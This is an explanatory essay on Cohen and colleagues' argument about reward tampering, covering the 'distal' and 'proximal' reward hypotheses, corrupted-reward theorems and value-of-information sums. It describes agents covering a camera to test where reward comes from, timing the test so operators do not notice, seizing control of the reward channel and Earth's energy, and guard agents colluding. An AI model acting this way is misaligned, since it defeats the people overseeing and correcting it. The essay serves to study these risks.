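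One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button that marks a reward as wrong. The proximal model could then become "the reward equals the number the camera sees, unless somebody is pressing the button". It would fit the whole history as well as before, so the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

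But the exception would have made the proximal model longer without changing the distal model. If it took 5 bits to describe, the odds would move by a factor of 32 in the distal model's favour. Cohen thought that enough such complications might stop an agent from taking the proximal model seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

### Every link in the chain

Each link between the box and the agent gives a hypothesis of its own, and in the interview Cohen followed the chain as far as the memory cell that holds the reward inside the computer:

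| Link | Hypothesis | What would make this number differ from the one before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | The reward equals the number on the display | |
| Camera | The reward equals the number in the image | A sheet of paper in front of the box |
| Character recognition | The reward equals the number the software extracts | A smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8 |
| Wire | The reward equals the number the wire carries | A device spliced into the wire |
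| Memory cell | The reward equals the number stored in the cell | A program that overwrites the cell |

If all five numbers have matched at every step, the argument about $b$ and $c$ applies to any pair of rows. The odds between the box and the memory cell are still the prior odds, and so are the odds between the camera and the wire.

A break in the chain only distinguishes hypotheses on one side of it from hypotheses on the other. If somebody holds up a sheet of paper, the number on the box differs from the other four, but those four still match each other. The agent could learn from this that the reward doesn't come straight from the box, but to learn whether the camera or the memory cell matters, it would need a break between those two.

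The chain also continues beyond the box, to the state of the world that the box reports. Because the box is never wrong, even an experiment couldn't separate a hypothesis about its display from one about the world. An experiment could separate them with a real instrument, which can be wrong. If a person types in how satisfied they are, they might press the wrong key, and then the reward would depend on the key and not on their satisfaction. Cohen and colleagues (2021) expect AIXI to become convinced that its reward depends on which key somebody presses, because that hypothesis is among its models and is true.

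### What determines the number, and what the designers meant by it

The hypotheses so far have all been about what determines the number the agent receives. What the designers meant that number to be evidence of is a different question, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature and reads 45°C because the patient has just dipped the thermometer in hot tea. This confirms that the reading depends on the temperature of whatever touches the thermometer's tip, but it doesn't show that the nurse wanted to know how hot the tea was. The nurse wanted to know whether the patient had a fever, and the reading was bad evidence about that.

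An intervention can likewise show an agent what determines its reward. If the box shows 0.62 and the agent holds up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it, it receives a reward of 1, which the distal model had ruled out. But consider two accounts of what the designers wanted:

- The designers want the world to be good. The reward was their report of how good it is, and the sheet of paper made the report false.
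- The sending of a high number is itself what satisfies the designers.

Both accounts are compatible with the reward depending on what the camera sees, and both predict a reward of 1 when the paper is in place. They would also make the same prediction for a spliced wire or an overwritten memory cell. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore always 1, so no number the agent receives can change their odds, whatever the agent does to the equipment.

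This distinction helps make sense of the abstract of the 2022 paper, where Cohen and colleagues wrote that their idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied the designers, and "no observation can refute that". This seems to conflict with their article in The Conversation, where the agent uses a sheet of paper to rule out one of its two hypotheses.

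The article is about what determines the reward, and an observation could in principle refute the proximal hypothesis about that. If a hidden cable ran straight from the box to the computer, the agent could cover the camera and find that its rewards still matched the box. With the wiring Cohen describes, the agent won't find this, because the proximal hypothesis is true and the reward does depend on what the camera sees.

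The abstract's claim is stronger if we read it as being about what the designers meant, because it then doesn't depend on the wiring. But the claim also applies in both directions, since no reward can refute the hypothesis that the designers care about the world. So the abstract states only that the agent "may" reach the other conclusion. Whether it does depends on its prior and on how its algorithm uses the reward. An agent built to maximise the number it receives needs to know only what determines that number. The designers' intent matters if the agent's goal treats the reward as evidence about something else.

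If the designers wrote to the agent to explain that they care about the world, their message would also be an observation, reaching the agent through a physical channel. To learn from it what the designers want, the agent must already assume something about how messages on that channel relate to the truth. How much it must assume is a mathematical question, and researchers had studied a version of it five years earlier.

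### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, started from the Markov decision process, which is the standard formal model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In their version every state $s$ has two rewards. The true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ is how good the state is by the designers' standards. The observed reward $\hat{R}(s)$ is the number that the agent receives there. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

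$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Where the reward channel works properly, $C_s$ leaves the number unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into a 1. A sheet of paper in front of the magic box would also corrupt the reward.

The robot can learn the observed rewards by going to each state and seeing what number it gets. Learning the true rewards, the formal counterpart of learning what the designers meant, is harder. But the framework assumes there is a true reward to learn, so it leaves out the possibility that the number doesn't measure anything.

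Everitt and colleagues illustrated the difference in a small simulated grid. One square had a true reward of 0.9, while a corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They ran Q-learning, a common model-free algorithm, 100 times for a million steps each. The agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt square, so its observed reward averaged 0.92 while its true reward averaged less than 0.01.

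That result concerns an algorithm that doesn't try to find the true reward. They also proved that, without further assumptions, trying wouldn't help. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

To put numbers on their example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 0.9 for each step it spends baking cakes and 1 for each step in the shower. Perhaps the shower's reward is false, and the true rewards are 0.9 for baking and 0 for showering. But perhaps the cakes' reward is false, and the true rewards are 0.1 for baking and 1 for showering. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases. Over 100 steps, it would do as follows:

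| What the robot does | True reward and regret if the shower's reward is false | True reward and regret if the cakes' reward is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only bakes | 90, regret 0 | 10, regret 90 |
| Only showers | 0, regret 90 | 100, regret 0 |
| Spends half its time on each | 45, regret 45 | 55, regret 45 |

In every row the two true rewards add up to 100, so anything the robot gains in one case it loses in the other. It can best limit its worst outcome by splitting its time, which reduces the largest possible regret from 90 to 45.

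The proof of the general theorem builds a mirrored pair like this for every possible environment. The mirror image replaces each true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ with $1 - \dot{R}(s)$, and replaces $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel out, so the observed rewards stay the same and any agent behaves identically in both environments. It follows that for any policy $\pi$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments the agent might be in,

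$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi})$$

Here $\text{Reg}$ is the regret in whichever environment is worst for the policy. Even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, since under that assumption the observed rewards have no connection with the true ones. The result is also about the worst case. A robot could do well if its prior correctly treated cake rewards as much more trustworthy than shower rewards, but it could not learn this by visiting states, because no number of visits changes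 the odds between an environment and its mirror image.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

Assuming that corruption is rare can help, depending on how the errors are distributed. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) studies an adversary who can tamper with the rewards that a Q-learning agent observes, and notes that related work lets the attacker corrupt only a small fraction of the rounds. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) notes that if rewards are otherwise free of noise, uncorrupted samples will eventually form a majority for each state and action, and the agent can recover the true reward by taking the median. For example, if seven visits to a state yield 0.3 and three yield 1, the median is 0.3.

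This wouldn't help the robot in the shower, because the shower gives a false reward on every visit, so the median of ten rewards would be false too. Everitt and colleagues considered this kind of systematic error and assumed that at most $q$ states are corrupt. They found that this assumption wasn't enough by itself, even for an agent that treats rewards only as evidence of the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing the robot observes elsewhere contradicts the shower's false reward.

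Their solution is *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can receive information about another state's reward. While in the kitchen, the robot could ask somebody whether showering is a good use of its time. This helps if the corruption depends on where the robot is and not on what the information is about, because the short circuit in the shower then doesn't affect an answer given in the kitchen.

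Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can take to be the kitchen and the shower. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. As far as it can tell, either number could be wrong, though not both. Now suppose that in each room the agent gets a report on both rooms, and both reports give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If either number were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that both numbers are right.

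The agent was lucky that the reports agreed. If they had disagreed about the shower, it would have known that one room was corrupt but not which. The general theorem therefore requires more sources. An agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- It can learn about the state from at least one place that it knows to be free of corruption, such as the laboratory that built it.
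- It can learn about the state from more than $2q$ places. At most $q$ of these can be wrong, so the majority is right. With $q = 3$, seven places are enough.

An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn about each state only from that state itself, so it meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues thought that agents that learn from stories or from occasional careful human evaluations could realistically meet them, because stories and evaluations can describe states the agent isn't in.

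So an observation can refute the idea that the designers wanted showering only if the agent already assumes a limit on corruption. The agent can't learn that limit from the same reports. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, without the assumption it can't distinguish an environment with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. In Bayesian terms, the assumption gives a prior probability of zero to every environment with more than $q$ corrupt states, which lets the agent choose between hypotheses that no data could distinguish.

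The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that its actions can't change how a state corrupts its feedback. Everitt and colleagues listed both assumptions as open problems, and both matter for the agent with the magic box. Suppose the designers give it three cameras and base its reward on the number that most of them show. Putting a sheet of paper in front of one camera would no longer change the reward. But an agent that can cover one camera can probably cover two, and the proximal hypothesis "the reward equals the number that most of the cameras show" fits every reward it has received.

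## Why a capable agent would test the two hypotheses

An agent that only watches the box and the camera agree keeps the odds it started with. But an agent can also act, and one thing it might do is make the two numbers differ. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run this experiment. In an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restated the six assumptions behind the argument and gave his reasons for them. Put simply, the four that lead up to the experiment are:

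1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and weighs the cost of learning something against what the knowledge would be worth.
3. Its prior does not overwhelmingly favour the distal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and it is cheap according to both of them.

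The other two concern whether the agent could gain control of its reward against human opposition.

### A sheet of paper in front of the camera

Suppose the box has shown 0.62 for some time. The agent holds a sheet of paper with the number 1 on it between the box and the camera. The next reward will be 0.62 if the distal hypothesis is true and 1 if the proximal hypothesis is true. The agent receives a reward of 1.

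The agent sees the box only through the camera, so while the paper is in the way it has to infer what the box shows. If the display read 0.62 just before and just after, it very probably read 0.62 in between, since holding up a sheet of paper barely affects how good the world is. The agent could be more certain if it repeated the test with other numbers. If it gets a reward of 0.15 when the sheet says 0.15, and 0.88 when the sheet says 0.88, the distal hypothesis could be true only if the box's display had changed to match the sheet both times.

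To allow for doubts of this sort, suppose each hypothesis leaves a 1% chance that the reward will match the other number. The reward of 1 then had a probability of 0.01 under the distal hypothesis and 0.99 under the proximal one, so the test divides the odds by 99. An agent that began with odds of 1,024 to 1 for the distal hypothesis, and whose tests go wrong independently of each other, will have these odds after $m$ tests:

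$$\frac{1024}{99^m}$$

| Tests in which the reward followed the camera | Odds for the distal hypothesis | Its probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | about 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 3 | about 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |

Two sheets of paper are enough to reverse a preference that 10,000 matching rewards would have left unchanged.

The agent could try to save the distal hypothesis by adding an exception: "the reward equals the number on the box, unless a sheet of paper is in the way, in which case it equals the number on the paper". If the exception takes 5 bits to describe, the amended hypothesis is still 5 bits shorter than the proximal one, and the agent would favour it by 32 to 1. But the amended hypothesis also implies that holding up a sheet with a 1 on it brings a reward of 1, so the agent has the same reason to do so. The agent would also need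 a new exception for every other way of misleading the camera, such as a photograph of the box or a second screen. At 5 bits each, the third exception would make the amended hypothesis longer than the proximal one.

### Does the agent need hypotheses about its reward?

The 2022 paper supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. Such an agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what might be causing the depression and what might relieve it. Cohen gave another example on Hear This Idea, in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each. To score well across all 50 plays of a game, it has to spend the first few finding out what raises the score. People have thought of both the distal and the proximal hypothesis, so an agent at least as good at forming hypotheses should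 think of them too.

The video games don't quite show that a capable agent would test the two hypotheses. A good player needs hypotheses about which events in a game raise the score, but it can play very well without any about the cable between the console and the screen. Cohen's essay offers a partial answer. An agent that has learned to investigate where reward comes from in unfamiliar settings should at least consider doing the same elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. This is plausible for investigation in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will investigate the camera.

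An agent might also do well without any hypotheses about the source of its reward, like the idealised learner in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Such an agent wouldn't deliberately compare the distal and proximal hypotheses, but if it happened to cover the camera while exploring, it would still learn that doing so leads to high returns. Cohen allows the comparison to be implicit, and he expects that in a neural network it would be some computation that amounts to testing hypotheses. A more radical objection, that training on reward needn't produce an agent that pursues reward, would affect every step of the argument.

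### When the answer is worth the cost

In the interview, Cohen illustrated rational planning with a case in which an agent should not run a test. The agent considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, and it cares only about its next five rewards. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so learning that the unlikely hypothesis is true could gain the agent at most 5 units. Since the chance of that is about one in a billion, the test is worth at most about five billionths of a unit, and almost any other use of the time would be better.

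In general, let $p$ be the probability of the proximal hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step from controlling the camera if that hypothesis is true, $n$ the number of steps the agent cares about, and $c$ the cost of a test that settles the matter. The test is worthwhile if

$$p \, g \, n > c$$

For an agent with odds of 1,024 to 1, $p$ is 1/1,025. Suppose it currently gets a reward of 0.7 per step and would get 1 if it controlled the camera, so $g$ is 0.3. If it has to give up one unit of reward to run the test, the test raises its expected total reward once $n$ is more than 1,025/0.3, or about 3,400 steps. At one step per second, that is less than an hour.

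The agent has a reason not to take control of the camera straight away. If the distal hypothesis is true, it would gain nothing by doing so and would have less time for improving the world. Suppose its reward would then fall from 0.7 to 0.5. At odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the distal hypothesis, taking control without a test would lose it about 0.2 per step on average. After one sheet of paper it would still expect to lose about 0.16, but after two it would expect to gain about 0.25. A test is valuable because its result can make taking control worthwhile. If controlling the camera took nothing away from the agent's other work, it could do so just in case, without a test.

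A single test using a sheet of paper isn't decisive if it has a 1% chance of error, but this changes the calculation very little. The agent expects the first test to favour the distal hypothesis about 99% of the time, and it can stop testing when that happens. On average, it would need only slightly more than one test.

Cohen expects advanced agents to reason like this because it is hard to act very competently without choosing sensibly which facts to learn. He doesn't claim that it is inevitable, since he has designed a theoretical agent that violates the assumption. That agent is pessimistic and judges each plan by the worst result that any of its credible world-models predicts. He told Hear This Idea that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning probably wouldn't produce such an agent unless somebody aimed for it. In the essay he is slightly less sure, because developers already penalise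 some agents for departing too far from human behaviour, and those agents may violate the assumption by accident. He expects this penalty to become much less useful once reinforcement learning is generally better than people.

### What an experiment could cost

The paper test seems to carry little risk under either hypothesis. Holding up a sheet with a 1 on it leaves the reward at 0.62 if the distal hypothesis is true and raises it to 1 if the proximal hypothesis is true. The sheet itself shouldn't lower the reward in either case, so the agent loses only the time and effort of holding it up. The agent also needs to falsify the camera's input only for a moment, which is much easier than keeping control of the camera.

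The agent could get some evidence without doing anything. If a smudge on the lens makes the camera read a 3 as an 8, and the agent can tell from earlier and later images what the box really showed, it can observe which number the reward followed. It would learn as much from this as from a test with a sheet of paper.

The designers could make deliberate tests harder, for example with tamper-proof wires, as one of the interviewers suggested. But they would have to prevent every easy experiment, including ones they hadn't thought of. In his essay, Cohen puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an extremely advanced agent in a particular setting has no easy experiment available. He accepts that tests may not be worthwhile for an agent with a short horizon, and that an agent that has stopped learning cannot use their results. He doubts that many developers would choose to stop an agent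 from learning, since an agent that keeps learning is more capable.

A more serious difficulty is that people may be watching. In The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so without risking much reward. An agent that blocks its own camera might alarm its operators, who could turn it off and end its rewards permanently. A longer horizon increases both the reward the agent could gain and the reward it could lose, so it does not make this risk more acceptable.

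In the example, let $q$ be the probability that the test gets the agent turned off. The expected loss is about $0.7qn$ and the expected gain is about $0.3n/1{,}025$. The $n$ cancels, so the agent should leave the camera alone if $q$ is greater than about 1 in 2,400. A very capable agent could look for a test that nobody would notice, or wait for a smudge on the camera. But the expected loss from testing still depends on how closely people watch the agent, as well as on how clever it is.

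### An agent that never dares to look

An agent can also expect a disaster when there is no danger. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed such an agent in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They gave AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that if it ever departs from a certain policy, it will receive zero reward from then on. Given this belief, the agent is rational to follow the policy as long as it expects to get more than some small amount of reward by doing so. It therefore never departs from the policy and never finds out that the belief is false.

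If the policy were "leave the camera alone", AIXI could collect a reward of 0.7 per step indefinitely without running the paper test. It would plan rationally throughout, but it would never believe that the test sacrifices little reward, even though that might be true. Its expectations about the policy it follows would also become accurate, so nothing it experienced would reveal the mistake.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this result from AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general. In William Thompson's problem of the two untested treatments, a doctor with a dogmatic prior could give every patient the same treatment forever, as long as it cured some of them. More generally, an agent that maximises expected reward won't necessarily explore enough to end up acting optimally, even if its prior gives some weight to every environment. So Cohen's conclusion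 depends on claims about the priors that advanced agents will have, as well as on Bayesian rationality.

A dogmatic prior can make an agent perform badly, however. In one of the examples, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Developers who wanted a capable agent would try to prevent this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling. An agent that uses this method picks one of its world-models at random, with a probability equal to the model's weight, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then picks again. With odds of 1,024 to 1 against the proximal hypothesis, it would pick that hypothesis about once in every 1,025 draws and try to control the camera. It would do this without calculating whether a test was worthwhile, so a standard remedy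 for too little exploration could lead to the experiment.

### How strong a prior would prevent the test

The third assumption needs the closest look, because the other three make little difference if the agent's prior rules the proximal hypothesis out. Cohen's essay doesn't claim that the agent will prefer the proximal hypothesis, or even find the two about equally likely. It claims only that the agent won't have such a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis that it dismisses it without evidence. The value-of-information formula shows how strong the bias would have to be. With the same gain of 0.3 per step and the same cost of one unit, the results are:

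| Extra bits needed to describe the proximal hypothesis | Prior odds for the distal hypothesis | Steps before a test pays | Time at one step per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 110 | under 2 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 3,400 | 57 minutes |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 3.5 million | 40 days |
| 40 | about a trillion to 1 | 3.7 trillion | 116,000 years |
| 60 | about $10^{18}$ to 1 | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 120 billion years |

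An agent with a long horizon should therefore run the test even if it thinks the proximal hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. But 60 bits of complexity would be enough to deter it permanently, and that is less information than eight letters of ordinary computer text. A hypothesis that has to describe a camera from scratch would need far more. So the third assumption depends mostly on whether the agent already has the concepts that the proximal hypothesis uses.

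Cohen thinks a rational chess program that has only ever encountered chess boards would take the distal hypothesis for granted. It would also struggle to run an experiment, since it can only move chess pieces. The only method Cohen could suggest on Hear This Idea was to send a message to the people watching through its pawn moves, and he thought this would be tricky. So the assumption that experiments take little effort probably fails here too.

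But this conclusion depends on what the program knows. If somebody built a chess player on top of a model that had already learned about computers and memory cells, the proximal hypothesis might take only a few extra bits to describe, even though the game was the same. Cohen expects developers to use pre-trained world-models as components of many advanced agents, which is one reason he believes the third assumption.

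His other reasons concern what developers will want. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, produce useful results while working on small, self-contained problems. Perhaps developers could restrict advanced agents to problems like these. Cohen replies that people had to realise that solving those problems would be useful. A very advanced agent would be better than people at picking such problems, so he expects its operators to have little incentive to keep it away from the real world. A developer worried about the paper test could still choose to restrict its agent.

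Cohen also argues that a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis would be dogmatic. People can see that the hypothesis is reasonable, and an agent that dismissed it would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, which would make it generally less competent. The argument works best against a bias that arises by accident. A designer might instead create a bias against only one kind of hypothesis, as *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* tries to do by penalising models for the memory they use. This wouldn't necessarily make the agent less competent during training, because as long as the box and the camera agree, an agent that is certain of the distal hypothesis predicts its rewards just as well as one that considers both hypotheses.

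Cohen accepts that there may be exceptions. He considers very advanced agents that plan over the long term and whose developers don't try to avoid his assumptions. He allows a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of these agents, but only a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He allows a 10% chance that the first assumption fails for at least 5% of them. He describes such figures as deliberately optimistic, and they aren't estimates from data.

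### Marking covered-camera rewards as invalid

If the agent's knowledge gives the proximal hypothesis a short description, the designers might try to lengthen it, for example by adding Cohen's button for marking a reward as wrong. If the exception for the button adds 5 bits to the description, a test becomes worthwhile after about 109,000 steps instead of 3,400. At one step per second, that is about 30 hours instead of under an hour.

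Ten exceptions of this size would add 50 bits, enough to reach the bottom row of the table, but only if the agent couldn't summarise them all in a single rule. If the designers use a button on Monday, a whistle on Tuesday and a red light on Wednesday, a capable agent may well notice the pattern. The rule "The reward equals what the camera sees, unless the designers signal otherwise" covers all three signals and any the designers invent later.

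The odds also depend on how the agent treats the rewards that the designers have marked. Cohen points out that if the agent sees no reward while somebody presses the button, the proximal hypothesis can predict any number for those moments. The simplest version, "the reward equals what the camera sees", then still fits everything the agent has observed without needing an exception, so the odds don't change. The designers get the extra 5 bits only if the agent treats the button as evidence that its true reward was *not* the number on the paper. In that case, Cohen suggests, the proximal hypothesis could predict a reward of zero whenever somebody presses the button.

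### More sensors

One interviewer proposed giving the agent several sources of information by using economic output, life satisfaction and life expectancy together. Cohen answered that the designers would still have to combine them into a single number, which would be worse than the number on the magic box because people care about more than economic output.

The idea is more promising if all the sensors measure the same thing. Suppose a camera reads the number on the box, a microphone records a person reading it aloud, a second person types it in, and the agent's reward is the median of the three. If a smudge makes the camera misread the box, the other two readings are still correct, so the reward still matches the box. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the reward equals the camera's reading. With the same 1% chance of error, each such misreading would divide the odds of that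 hypothesis, relative to the distal one, by 99.

The arrangement resembles Dretske's cases of animals that can detect the same thing in two ways, such as the kangaroo rat that can see or hear a rattlesnake. Cohen didn't make this comparison in the interview, and it goes beyond his argument, but it helps show how much extra sensors could achieve. Because the rat can also hear the snake, the sight of the snake can't be the content of the rat's state. The other two sensors likewise let the agent reject the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera alone. In both cases, the one remaining rival to the distant object is a combination of the signals. For the agent, this is the hypothesis that the reward equals the sensors' combined output.

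Dretske's answer was that learning keeps changing the list of stimuli, while the snake stays the same. Designers could copy this by periodically replacing the sensors. A hypothesis that lists the sensors in use at each time would grow with every replacement, so ten replacements at 5 bits each would add 50 bits. But "whatever the connected sensors jointly report" covers every replacement without getting longer. A similar phrase posed a problem for Garson's version of Dretske's argument, where one could reply by appealing to function. That reply isn't available here, because an agent that ranks hypotheses by length ignores function.

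The comparison also fails at the point where the signals meet. The rat's different routes all lead to one brain state, but nobody proposes that this state is about itself. The agent's sensors all lead to one number in the computer's memory, and that number could be what the reward depends on. Adding sensors can rule out hypotheses about the individual sensors but not the one about the memory cell, so a proximal hypothesis remains however many sensors there are.

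Extra sensors do increase the agent's loss from running a test, because it has to mislead two of the three at once to change the median. If this doubles the loss from one unit to two, a test becomes worthwhile after about 6,800 steps instead of 3,400, the same delay that one extra bit in the proximal hypothesis would cause. To match the effect of 50 extra bits, the designers would have to multiply the loss by about $10^{15}$. The agent might also be able to avoid the sensors altogether by running its test on the wire that carries the median.

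Cohen's essay makes the more general claim that changing the kind of information an agent gets about its goal doesn't remove the ambiguity. He considers a proposal to have people rate histories that never happened, so that the agent also learns what its reward would have been in those cases. The raters would have to judge each history from a record of the agent's actions and observations. If the agent in one history secretly ran other programs that gained power on its behalf, while its observations looked entirely normal, the raters couldn't know that anything was wrong. The agent could learn from their ratings that a state of the world is good if a person who saw only the record would think so. That is again a proximal hypothesis, and it gives the agent a reason to make the record look good.

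### What the test leaves open

The paper test shows that the number the agent receives depends on what the camera sees, which the designers already knew because they connected the camera. This result counts against acting on the distal hypothesis only if the agent's goal is the number it receives. Cohen's example assumes such an agent, which values a 1 from the paper exactly as much as a 1 from the box.

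Now suppose an agent's goal is a high number on the box, and it uses the camera only to find out what that number is. When it covers the camera with a sheet of paper and receives a 1, it learns that the camera is unreliable when covered. It is like a nurse who finds out that the patient has dipped the thermometer in tea. The sensible response is to disregard the reading and remove the paper.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a forum post, gives a formal account of a similar agent. The agent doesn't perceive its reward directly, and the reward is not a function of what it has observed. At any moment, the agent can estimate the reward by running an experiment, though doing so may have drawbacks. Looking at the box with an uncovered camera would be such an experiment, and covering the camera would only spoil the result.

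But an agent that treats the number as evidence still has to work out what it is evidence of. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it may hypothesise that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its designers. Neither the paper test nor its earlier rewards can settle this. If its prior gives this hypothesis enough weight, the agent has a reason to send itself high rewards.

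## What the agent optimises under each hypothesis

As long as an agent can't affect the camera, its behaviour doesn't depend on which hypothesis it believes. The only way to raise the number the camera sees is then to raise the number on the magic box, so either way the agent tries to improve the world. The same is true of an agent whose reward is a number that a person types in to report how satisfied they are. The hypotheses lead to different actions only when the agent can reach the channel:

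| Situation | Best plan under the distal hypothesis | Best plan under the proximal hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magic box, camera out of reach | Improve the world | Improve the world |
| Magic box, camera within reach | Improve the world | Put a 1 in front of the camera and keep it there |
| Typist, keyboard out of reach | Satisfy the typist | Satisfy the typist |
| Typist, keyboard within reach | Satisfy the typist | Enter a 1 and keep the typist away from the keys |

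An agent that can't reach the channel will behave as its designers wanted, but they can't infer from that behaviour what it would do if it could reach the channel.

An agent that believes the distal hypothesis might also seek power, as Cohen conceded on Hear This Idea, because power would help it make sure that the world goes well. In the magic box example, he counts this as good behaviour by definition, because the box's number would fall if the agent's use of power made the world worse. The typist example has no such perfect measure, but Cohen points out that the typist might be unhappy about an agent taking over the world to keep them satisfied, which gives an agent that wants a satisfied typist a reason not to take over.

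This restraint works only if the typist would find out, and if the agent can't change what satisfies the typist. Cohen thinks maximising one person's satisfaction is not quite what we want, but would at least require a pretty good world. Under the proximal hypothesis, the typist's displeasure matters to the agent only while the typist can still reach the keyboard.

### Securing the camera

A sheet of paper with a 1 on it gives the agent a reward of 1 until somebody takes it down. To keep the reward at 1, the agent has to stop people from doing so, and Cohen's last two assumptions are about whether it can:

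5. Taking control is possible. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some of them would probably let it gain the power it needs, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find them.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that can be won.

One interviewer objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. But those groups faced opponents about as capable as themselves, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent far more capable than its opponents. The sixth assumption seems hard to dispute if one accepts the fifth. The fifth depends on what the agent can do, which designers can influence.

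In The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors argue from these assumptions that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce those risks. People would have to compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth, and if they lost, they would have none left to live on.

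### From one camera to all the energy

There is a large gap between wanting a high camera reading and taking everybody's energy. One interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal off its surroundings and show the camera pieces of paper. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. He imagined an agent already almost certain of maximum reward for the next million years that could raise the probability from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. He argued that it would do so, because it picks the actions that lead to the most reward.

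The comet defence raises the probability by $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Over a million years, this is worth up to 0.9 years of maximum reward, so the agent would give up quite a lot of reward to get it. An agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ can expect at most 100 units of reward in total, so the same improvement is worth at most 0.00009 units to it, and it wouldn't give up even one step of reward for the defence.

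For an agent with a long horizon, the gain from each extra joule soon becomes tiny, but the agent has no other use for the joule. People stop spending on safety because they also want other things, whereas this agent's reward depends only on the camera. Cohen says it is unclear how to give an agent our sense that using energy is bad. A designer could deduct reward for each joule used, but the deduction would reach the agent through the same channel, and an agent that controls the channel can remove it.

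The agent risks losing its honest reward if it tries to take control. Suppose it gets an honest reward of 0.7 per step, would get 1 per step if it took control, and would get 0 if it tried and failed, because people would turn it off. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, it should try only if its chance of success is above 70%. An honest reward of 0.95 would raise the threshold to 95%. But an agent that expects its operators to replace it halfway through its horizon has less to lose, so at an honest reward of 0.7 its threshold would be 35%.

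So the conclusion doesn't follow for an agent that would probably lose, and Cohen accepts this. When an interviewer asked whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters for the same reason, he doubted it, because people would shut down an agent that did anything that looked bad. His argument therefore predicts that such agents would behave well, so their good behaviour is not much evidence about what a more capable agent would do.

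The other interviewer asked whether the ambiguity about reward matters much, or whether the danger comes mostly from the agent's incentive to prevent intervention. Cohen answered that for his argument to hold, the agent must take seriously the possibility that its reward comes from something very near to it, and must have some way to gain enough power to take over that source. The power alone could serve good ends, as it does for the agent that aims for a high number on the magic box.

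### Other agents as guards

If people can't contain a very capable agent, they might build other agents to help. Cohen expects this to fail if those agents also maximise reward over the long term, because the first four assumptions apply to them too, so they would take control of their own rewards if they could. The most capable agent could offer to run a program that secures maximum reward for all of them forever if they don't raise the alarm, and Cohen sees no reason why they would refuse.

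Cohen argued that two equally capable agents would probably also cooperate, since one comet defence could protect both rewards. An interviewer then proposed rewarding one agent for thwarting the other. Cohen considered this unstable because a small advantage for either agent could decide the outcome. For example, if both agents act by advising people, either one would lose most of its influence if people stopped trusting it.

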